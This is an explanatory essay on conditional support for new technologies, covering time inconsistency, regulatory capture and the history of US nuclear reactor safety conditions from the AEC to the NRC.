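# Technologies promoted on the condition that they be developed safely: what happened to the conditions

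## What does it mean to support a technology on condition that it is safe?

Governments, companies and members of the public often support a new technology on condition that its developers keep it safe. This is *conditional support*, and a *safety condition* is the stated requirement that developers must meet before they proceed or while they do. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building a reactor on condition that it settle open safety questions before running it. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California proposed containment rules for experiments on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. People have since attached conditions to gene editing, research on deliberately cooling the planet, social media and advanced AI.

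A conditional supporter of a technology can name in advance a safety finding that would end their support. Someone who cannot name one is a plain supporter, even if they care a good deal about safety. Opponents would stay opposed even after a clean safety report.

A moratorium is a halt, usually for a set time or until some question is answered. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing new findings on nuclear fission, and in the 1970s the biologist Paul Berg and others asked for a pause in some DNA research itself, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts. A moratorium can also lead to conditional support. In 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and other scientists called for a global moratorium on making children from edited sperm, eggs or embryos. Their text, which UNAM Global carries, rejects a permanent ban. They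 wanted a fixed period with no clinical use, followed by national approval only where certain conditions hold. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019) reports that they had about five years in mind. No safety result, however good, would have let a clinic proceed during that period, but a good enough result could afterwards. If nobody yet knows how to meet a condition, it works as a moratorium without an end date.

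### The parts of a condition

Suppose a company wants to store hydrogen in a disused salt cavern beneath a town, and the council backs the plan on condition that the cavern leaks less than one kilogram a day. That limit is the *requirement*. The *trigger*, the event or finding that brings a condition into force, is the first filling. The county fire inspector, who measures the leak, is the *judge*. If the cavern fails the test, the company loses its licence, which is the *sanction*. It also matters whether the test comes before or after the company and the town have spent their money.

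Small changes to any of these can make the condition ineffective. If the company's own engineer judges whether the condition is met, the council learns only what the company chooses to report. If the condition takes effect only at "commercial operation", the company can run the cavern as a pilot for ten years without triggering it. If the company promises to keep leaks low but no law enforces the promise, it has made a *voluntary commitment*, and the only penalty for breaking it may be a loss of trust.

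Several parties can attach conditions to the same plant. The company might promise to stay under five kilograms a day while the inspector's licence sets a limit of one, and a residents' association might support the project only if the company also pays for gas alarms. The company could keep its own promise and fail to meet the other two conditions. In a real case, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote rules for recombinant DNA laboratories in 1977 that went beyond the federal ones, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections.

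Promoters may also offer conditions for reasons besides safety. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an international atomic agency as an effort to share civilian technology and check the spread of weapons, but also to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks. She adds that states negotiated the line between safe and dangerous uses, which was never simply inherent in the technology. They adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

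### Collingridge's dilemma

Anyone who sets a condition early does so before much is known about the harm. The British scholar David Collingridge made this problem central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote and discuss this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

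The second half of the dilemma is due to what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, firms and habits grow up around a new technology, so changing it means changing them too. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. Competition makes the problem worse, because rivals racing to perfect one design stop looking at alternatives.

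Experience shows that new technologies can sometimes be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they cannot. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article covering some forty years of regulation, finds control easier where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a novel engine emits well-understood pollutants. Control is also easier where operators can build in layers of precaution, as in civil aviation, and where the danger comes from research that public funders can halt. It is harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people choose to use the product, or where the technology is too loosely defined to regulate as one thing, as with synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

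A safety condition is one way around the dilemma. The supporter lets the technology start and decides beforehand what will happen if there is bad news about its safety. But by then, the people who made the arrangement may no longer want to carry it out.

### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent when it was in someone's interest to make it but is no longer in their interest to keep it. The standard account, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), includes the example of a flood plain. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to pay for dams and levees. Without a law against building, people build houses because they expect this protection, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

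The model behind the example has two periods. The government sets a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, while citizens make decisions x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, at each date, it is the best choice given everything already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. When the second date arrives x₁ is history, and a government choosing π₂ in this way leaves out one term that the best overall plan would include:

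(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The policy citizens expect later can change what they do now, and those early decisions can matter to society, both directly and through their effect on later decisions. Unless one of these two effects is zero, choosing what is best at each moment gives a worse result than a rule fixed in advance.

Invented figures for the cavern illustrate how this affects a safety condition. Once running, the plant is worth €20 million to the town, but the town must first spend €15 million on a road and a pipeline. An unlined cavern would leak and cause €8 million of harm. A lining would prevent the leak and cost the company €5 million. The town therefore gains €5 million if the cavern is lined and loses €3 million if it isn't, so a council deciding before the town had spent anything would refuse an unlined cavern.

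Once the town has built the road, closing a leaking plant leaves it €15 million worse off, while letting the plant run leaves it only €3 million worse off. A conscientious council will therefore waive the condition, and a company that expects the waiver will not pay for the lining. If the test had come before the road, the council would have had good reason to enforce the condition, and the company would have had good reason to pay for the lining.

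A safety promise can be broken without anyone being foolish or dishonest. Kydland and Prescott stress that the later decision-maker need not be short-sighted, and may weigh the whole future correctly yet have no reason to consider how the expectation of leniency affected choices already made. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. The sincerity of whoever makes a safety promise is therefore weak evidence that it will last, and a better guide is what would have to be given up to enforce it when it falls due.

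Kydland and Prescott favour binding rules, while Collingridge wanted decisions that people can easily correct. A safety condition needs some of both. It should change when people learn more about the hazard, but not just because it has become inconvenient. Writing this down is easy, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it is being followed.

### Regulatory capture

The council in the example wanted what was best for the town, but the Chicago economist George Stigler thought that regulators often serve somebody else. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that an industry has more reason than the public to follow the policies that affect it. By his figures, US oil import quotas cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American.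 That was too little for most people to bother studying oil policy, but the oil companies had a strong reason to campaign for the quotas. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to work for a more obliging successor.

Rules that look like safety rules can serve this purpose. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Stigler found that weight limits were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where longer rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

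That evidence is weaker than the article's fame suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a rival explanation. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls, but heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so a regulator acting in the public interest might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler overstated his case, since businesses often fight costly rules and lose, and that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which others later attached to his name.

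A stricter definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, limits regulatory capture to cases where an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed as a measure of the public interest. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. Scholars often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railways' view as it grew older. The letter is evidence only of what Olney expected, not of what the commission did. In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of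 degree.

### Five outcomes

A condition can end up in one of five ways.

| Outcome | Test | In the cavern case |
|---|---|---|
| Honoured | The condition came due and the developer met it as first stated | The inspector measures 0.6 kg a day at the first filling |
| Revised on evidence | The judge changed the condition because new findings about the hazard justified it | Trials show that leaks of up to 5 kg disperse harmlessly, and the limit rises to 2 kg |
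| Dropped | Those responsible abandoned the condition, openly or quietly, without such findings | The council waives the test to protect jobs |
| Redefined | The words stayed but their meaning changed, so that existing practice met them | "Leak" no longer covers gas lost through the valves, where most of it escapes |
| Untested | The trigger never came | The company never fills the cavern |

Two of these are easy to misjudge. An untested condition can be mistaken for a success, though nobody has yet had to give anything up to keep it. After a failed test, the condition is still in force if the inspector revokes the licence, but if everyone carries on as before, they have dropped it, whatever the licence says.

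The hardest distinction to draw is between revising a condition in response to evidence and redefining it, since both leave the developer with an easier test and an official reason for it. It helps to ask what people knew, who decided on the change and who gained from it.

If a safety rule is loosened because of new knowledge, the finding should come before the change and concern the hazard, since news about costs or competitors does not make a leak less dangerous. It also matters whether the person judging the finding would have tightened the rule had it gone the other way. Whether a record without accidents counts as a finding depends on how rare the hazard is. Ten years of daily readings are good evidence about routine leaks but weak evidence about a rare explosion, since a plant with a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster each year has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years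 unharmed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the same point about low death tolls in systems where disasters are rare but severe. It also cites work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that political pressure pushes people to resolve uncertainty in favour of a larger catch.

A change to a safety condition deserves more trust if the people who decided on it do not depend on the developer for their budget or careers and have published their reasons, and less trust if the developer drafted the new wording.

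Gain is the weakest of the three signs that a condition has been redefined rather than revised. Redefinition does leave a trace, because a practice that would have failed the old condition passes the new one unchanged. But an honest revision usually pleases the developer too, and good rules can enrich the firms they bind. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small rivals do, even where the requirement benefits patients on balance. A developer's profit from a changed condition is therefore a reason to examine the findings closely, but if they hold up, the change is still a revision.

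## Did the agency that promoted nuclear power also make it safe?

From 1954 to 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote the safety conditions for civilian nuclear reactors and judged whether companies had met them, while under orders from Congress to get reactors built. This arrangement is called a *dual mandate*. Five commissioners appointed by the president ran the AEC, which also made the country's nuclear weapons.

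### The hurry to build

The federal government held a near monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened it to private companies. Congress directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and to write rules that would protect the public from radiation. In the official account, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that one agency could not do both jobs and build weapons without the jobs interfering with one another.

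Forecasters in the early 1950s expected atomic power to matter eventually, but they saw no immediate shortage of electricity. Officials were worried about competition from Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. After the hydrogen bomb, President Eisenhower's government also badly wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good.

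The electricity companies were less eager. A nuclear plant would cost far more than a coal plant and would earn no quick profit, and a General Electric manager told Congress that accidents might happen however careful everyone was. The AEC tried to attract the companies with free research and seven years of free nuclear fuel loans. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, thought this was too slow. In 1956 they backed a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The House of Representatives defeated it by only 203 votes to 191, which left the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, under heavy pressure to prove that private industry could build nuclear plants.

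The AEC wrote its safety rules while it was also promoting nuclear power. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He and his colleagues still wanted rules, because they knew one bad accident could set the industry back by years. But they had little experience to base the rules on. Engineers did not yet know how well metals would last under stress inside a reactor, or exactly how water would react with hot uranium.

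The AEC licensed each plant in two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant on incomplete information if it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk to the public. The AEC had to decide whether the actual reactor was safe only when the company applied for an operating licence, after it had paid to build the plant. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application, but the commissioners made the decision. Walker and Wellock report that officials knew the two-step process was open to dispute but saw no other way to get reactors built quickly.

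### A breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. In an ordinary reactor, water slows the neutrons that split the uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves them at full speed, and some of them turn a surrounding blanket of uranium into plutonium, so the reactor makes more fuel than it uses. Liquid sodium carries away the heat, and sodium can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

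Designers want a reactor whose chain reaction weakens as the core gets hotter, because the reactor then tends to correct itself. In a small experimental breeder in Idaho called EBR-I, the reaction sometimes grew stronger instead. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes an experiment to investigate this on 29 November 1955, which the scientists knew might melt the core. The operator misunderstood an order and used the slow control rods. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown. The incident took about two seconds, and part of the core melted. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

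On 6 June 1956, the advisory committee wrote to the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. Its members doubted that the company could get the information by its planned opening date unless the AEC did much more research. They wanted proof that the EBR-I instability could not occur in the new design, evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted, and results from EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that the AEC did not expect to run before 1959.

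The committee was less united than its letter suggests. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led its work on fast reactors, was about 95 per cent confident that the proposed experiments would settle the matter, but he thought some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent. Brooks was still uneasy about the lack of a prototype. He wrote that experiments could answer the questions people had already thought of, but new machines always brought surprises, often in some "apparently trivial detail".

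On 28 June, Strauss tried to convince a hostile House subcommittee that private industry was making progress. He said the company had already spent $8 million and would break ground on 8 August, and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who was asking for more research money, read aloud the advisory committee's conclusions, which the public might otherwise never have heard.

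The Joint Committee, which had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed", asked for the letter. The AEC sent it with a request for confidentiality, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, sent it back. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. Its officials argued, reasonably, that advisers would stop being frank if outsiders could read their advice, but Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, had already given the company a copy in mid-June. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that asking for secrecy had been "a mistake".

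By then the commissioners had approved the permit, voting three to one in early August, with Murray against. The AEC's staff had agreed with the advisers about what was unknown but were more hopeful that the company, which had since promised to run many of the recommended tests, would find out in time. Commissioner Harold Vance said that they would not ordinarily issue a permit unless reasonable safety requirements had been met, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". He asked for the word "conditional" in the permit, which only added emphasis because the AEC's regulations already made such permits conditional.

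The condition was a real one. As quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), it required a final hazards report showing "reasonable assurance" that running the finished reactor would not endanger the public. The advisers' chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that the AEC had not really gone against their advice and called the result "temporarily a happy solution".

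### Could the AEC refuse a finished reactor?

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit. Their motives were mixed, since organised labour wanted publicly owned power plants and 1956 was an election year. But they made a serious argument that heavy investment in the reactor would create "irresistible pressure" to let it run.

The AEC gave the unions a hearing from January to August 1957 and left the permit in force throughout. Price warned the AEC's outside consultants that testifying for the unions might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. Halfway through the hearing, the AEC announced a contract giving the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. Congress, at the Joint Committee's urging, refused to authorise the money.

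The hearing did air the technical dispute. The physicist Hans Bethe, testifying for the company, explained how engineers could run the reactor at low power, vary the power slightly, and detect an instability well before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious advisers, accepted the method but wanted the company to wait until someone had established what went wrong in EBR-I. Four members of the advisory committee said that research had advanced since June 1956 but still stood by the letter.

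The AEC upheld its permit in 1958 and again in 1959. In the final decision, the commissioners limited their finding of reasonable assurance of safety by adding the phrase "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". They said they would demand more assurance before letting the reactor run. They called the idea that they would feel pressure to protect the company's investment "quite absurd", because the company knew the risk it was taking. A federal appeals court disagreed in June 1960, ruling two to one that the AEC had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation.

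A year later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve current problems during construction. The Joint Committee had known about two-step licensing for years without trying to change it. Everyone agreed that the law forbade the AEC to consider the company's spending when it decided on the operating licence. Brennan noted that industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to use it, but Congress had left the bill unchanged.

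Justice William Douglas thought this unrealistic. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote in dissent, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wanted to be responsible for a white elephant. Kydland and Prescott made much the same point sixteen years later with their flood plain example. Brennan answered that the law barred the AEC from giving in to that pressure. The law offers some protection, but a commissioner who wants a reactor to run can usually find a technical reason to allow it. McCullough himself had told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

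The AEC did let the reactor run, and it started up at low power in 1963. The AEC would have licensed it anyway if the tests had gone well, so this does not prove Douglas right. On 5 October 1966 a metal plate came loose near the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. Repairs and investigation kept it closed until 1970, and it shut for good in 1972.

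A loose plate is the kind of trivial detail Brooks had in mind. It is unclear whether a prototype would have caught it, since its vessel might have been slightly different and had no such plate. The advisers' two specific fears, an instability like the one in EBR-I and a breach of containment, did not come true.

### Insuring against a disaster

The companies had their own condition, which concerned insurance. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but an accident could conceivably cost more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would finish its Indian Point plant near New York but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

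In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat about thirty miles from a large city. They expected no deaths if containment held, but estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage if half of the radioactive fission products escaped in unfavorable weather. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely, although nobody had the operating experience to estimate its probability reliably.

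That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would provide $500 million of cover on top of the private $60 million. Walker and Wellock describe the $500 million figure as rather arbitrary. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage, but Anderson did not want to make an unlimited commitment to the industry. The total of $560 million was 8 per cent of the worst-case damage estimate in WASH-740. Congress could vote more money after a disaster, but it had not promised to.

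The Act guaranteed victims of a smaller accident far more compensation than they would otherwise have had. It also weakened the penalty for a very large accident, because the company would not have to pay for most of the harm. The company would still lose its plant and probably its business, so it had plenty of reason to be careful. But companies had refused to bear this risk, and Congress responded by moving much of it to taxpayers and people living nearby.

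The companies got their condition met within about a year of making it clear, because they could withdraw and the AEC had nobody else to build the reactors. People near Lagoona Beach could make no such threat, but they did gain something from the bargaining. Anderson attached three reforms to the insurance bill, which made the advisory committee permanent by law, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to get the insurance.

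### Why bigger reactors were a different problem

In the mid-1960s the industry began to grow quickly. General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it, and Westinghouse followed with similar offers. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The new plants were much larger than earlier ones. Oyster Creek was to produce 515 megawatts of electricity, and by the time it opened in 1969 the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 units that were larger still, most of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. When designers began work on plants of this size, no one had operated one larger than about 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by half while its caseload grew about sevenfold.

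A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this *decay heat* can melt the core. Experts were confident that the containment buildings of the early, smaller reactors would hold even if this happened, so the AEC treated containment as the last line of defence.

Larger cores produced more decay heat, but the manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor below, or set off a steam or chemical explosion. The advisory committee pressed the AEC to investigate, and in October 1967 a task force led by the reactor expert William Ergen reported that a melted core could breach containment. Public safety now depended on preventing the core from melting, and therefore on the emergency core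 cooling system, which would flood the core with water if the normal supply failed.

Hardly anyone had tested an emergency core cooling system. The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build a reactor in Idaho for this purpose, but the project fell years behind. It was poorly managed, its design changed, and the AEC moved money from it to the breeder programme over the objections of its own regulatory staff and the advisory committee. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman from 1961 to 1971, considered the breeder a national priority. Moving the money is the AEC's hardest decision of these years to defend on safety grounds, because utilities were already building the reactors that needed the tests.

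### The tests of 1970 and 1971

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with a small model reactor. They heated an imitation core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure inside the vessel held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

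The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor, and the water followed different channels. The failure was therefore poor evidence that a real plant's cooling system would fail. But it surprised the investigators, which meant that the calculations they used to predict such accidents were flawed. Without a full-scale test, the AEC's confidence in emergency cooling rested largely on those calculations.

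The news came at a bad time. Utilities short of power were demanding faster licences, and Seaborg was trying to persuade President Nixon to support the breeder. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. It set up a task force to study the problem, but announced "interim acceptance criteria" in June 1971, before the task force had finished. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. Price, by then director of regulation, said he was confident that the criteria would keep core temperatures under control.

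The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called the AEC's interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and critics demanded a halt to licensing and the closure of all 11 plants then running. Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories expressed some of the same doubts more mildly. The AEC kept the plants open and agreed to public hearings, partly to avoid having the same argument over every licence. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's experts contradicted one another in public. The final rule made changes to the interim one that Walker and Wellock call small but important.

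### The end of the commission

By then the AEC had made enemies over several other issues. It had refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes, arguing that the law covered only radiation. The courts accepted that argument, but in July 1971 a federal appeals court found that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to consider the environment. A plan to bury nuclear waste in Kansas collapsed the following year.

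Seaborg's successor, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal the ruling. In October 1971 he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said promotion had been justified while the industry was getting started, but the AEC should now act as a referee. He was trying to end the dual mandate by changing how the agency behaved. This didn't satisfy the critics, who wanted promotion and regulation split between two agencies.

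After the Lagoona Beach vote, Anderson had asked his staff to study separating the AEC's regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. They advised against it because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 finally brought about the split, because Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. Critics had demanded the reform for the sake of safety, but it passed with the help of people who hoped it would speed up construction. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress gave the AEC's research and promotion to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

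### Carelessness or haste?

Some critics thought that the AEC did not care enough about safety. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the dose of routine radiation that the AEC permitted. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. Gofman called the AEC's limits "legalized murder". Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan, freelance writers quoted in *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), warned that a single accident might kill tens or even hundreds of thousands of Americans.

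Walker and Wellock are less critical. In their view, the AEC took safety seriously and did not rank promotion above it in principle, but saw growth as the more immediate need. Commissioners could see whether a company was building a reactor but not whether the reactor was safe, and they found it easier to assume that science would solve any safety problems later.

These historians worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited many of the AEC's staff and rules and might have preferred a lenient account of the AEC. Walker says the commission placed no restrictions on him and gave him full access to the records. The books support his statement, since they contain much of the best evidence against the AEC, including Vance's admission and the attempt to hide the Idaho tests.

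On radiation, the record supports the historians. For their figure, Gofman and Tamplin assumed that the whole population received the dose that the AEC calculated for someone standing at a plant's fence all day, every day. Most plants in 1968 released less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases, and most radiation experts sided with the AEC. Still, in June 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives that would in effect cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to calm the public. The industry protested the proposal, which an agency indifferent to safety would have been unlikely to make.

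The critics have the better case on accidents. Each time a safety question threatened to delay construction, the AEC found a way to keep building while it looked for the answer, and twice it tried to keep the question from Congress. It might have behaved better with more staff or time, but it was under orders to hurry, and it had taken money from research that could have provided answers. No accident at a commercial reactor killed anyone outside the plant in these years, but that is weak evidence of safety because so few large reactors had run for long.

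The AEC's two conditions best fit different outcomes among the five. The Lagoona Beach company *honoured* the condition in its permit, in that the AEC made the required safety finding before the reactor ran, though the AEC was judging a project it had helped to promote. The earlier requirement, reasonable assurance before construction, was close to *redefined*, because the AEC kept the phrase but accepted a degree of assurance that Vance said would ordinarily have been too low. The Supreme Court found this lawful, and arguably the rule had been that loose from the start.

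The AEC *dropped* its reliance on containment as a barrier that would hold whatever else failed, which had been a premise of licensing more than a written rule. Ergen's group had found that the hazard was worse than people thought, which was a reason for a stricter condition, but the AEC went on licensing large reactors that relied on a cooling system it had not tested. A defender might still call the change a revision, because it followed a genuine finding. The cooling criteria were *revised on evidence*, toward greater safety, although it took a leak of unfavorable information and a year and a half of hearings to get a rule that outsiders had been able to examine.

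The AEC made reactors safer than the industry would have on its own, but it did not make safety a condition of building them. In the early 1960s, public opposition helped to stop two plants, one in the middle of New York City and one beside the San Andreas fault at Bodega Bay in California, before anyone had built a reactor at either site.

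## Did nuclear safety rules hold once an independent regulator took over?

As Walker and Wellock point out, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the final say on safety questions, whereas the AEC's safety staff could lose an argument to colleagues who wanted reactors built.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the control panel readings were confusing, and the operators did not realise the reactor was losing water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies covering two decades found no extra cancers nearby that researchers could attribute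 to the accident.

The NRC had not expected this kind of accident. Its staff had worried mainly about a large pipe breaking, but a minor fault and a series of mistakes had destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had given warning in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but none reached Three Mile Island.

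President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. The commission thought the NRC had inherited some of the AEC's promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

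The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It set stricter rules for training and licensing operators, put at least two inspectors at each plant, and opened an office to study faults reported from all plants. It also required every plant to have an emergency plan for the area within ten miles. These rules were *revised on evidence* and made stricter, though the evidence had been available since 1977.

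### When a finished plant could not meet the rule

The emergency planning rule assumed that state and local officials would help, but the NRC could not force them to. New York soon refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Massachusetts refused for Seabrook, a plant across the border in New Hampshire that cost over $6 billion, arguing that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches nearby. Shoreham's owner eventually agreed with New York not to run the plant. In 1988 the NRC adopted a "realism rule", which assumed that officials would do their best in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand. This allowed the NRC to judge a plan written by the utility alone, and it licensed Seabrook on that basis.

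It was sensible to assume that state officials would respond to an accident, since no governor would stand by during a meltdown, and Congress probably did not mean to give neighbouring states a veto. But police who have refused to rehearse a plan will probably carry it out less well. The NRC redefined what counted as an adequate plan after the owner had built the plant, although it had learned nothing new about evacuating beaches.

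In 2001 the NRC faced the pressure that Justice Douglas had predicted in the Lagoona Beach case. Its staff suspected cracks in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December for inspection. The company wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

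The NRC did sometimes impose rules that cost the industry money. In 1991 it made every plant run a proper maintenance programme, over the industry's objections. In the 1990s, after whistleblowers and investigators exposed hundreds of failings at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC kept the plant's reactors shut until the commissioners voted to let them restart. But NRC staff had known for years that one Millstone unit was moving more fuel at a time than the rules allowed.

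### Turning "safe enough" into a number

The AEC and the early NRC mostly relied on judgement. Experts decided which accidents were credible and required several layers of protection against each. In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a severe accident was. His *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, used what engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment.

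The method takes how often an initial fault occurs and multiplies it by the chance of each further failure. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years and either of two pumps could replace the water, but each pump fails one time in 100. If the pump failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, so this sequence would melt the core once in 10 million years.

Backups protect a reactor less well when a single fault can disable them along with the main equipment. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama looked for air leaks with a lighted candle and set fire to cable insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups. Suppose a reactor core melts only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails independently one time in 100. Both would then fail one time in 10,000. If a shared fault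 also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the core melts about eleven times as often.

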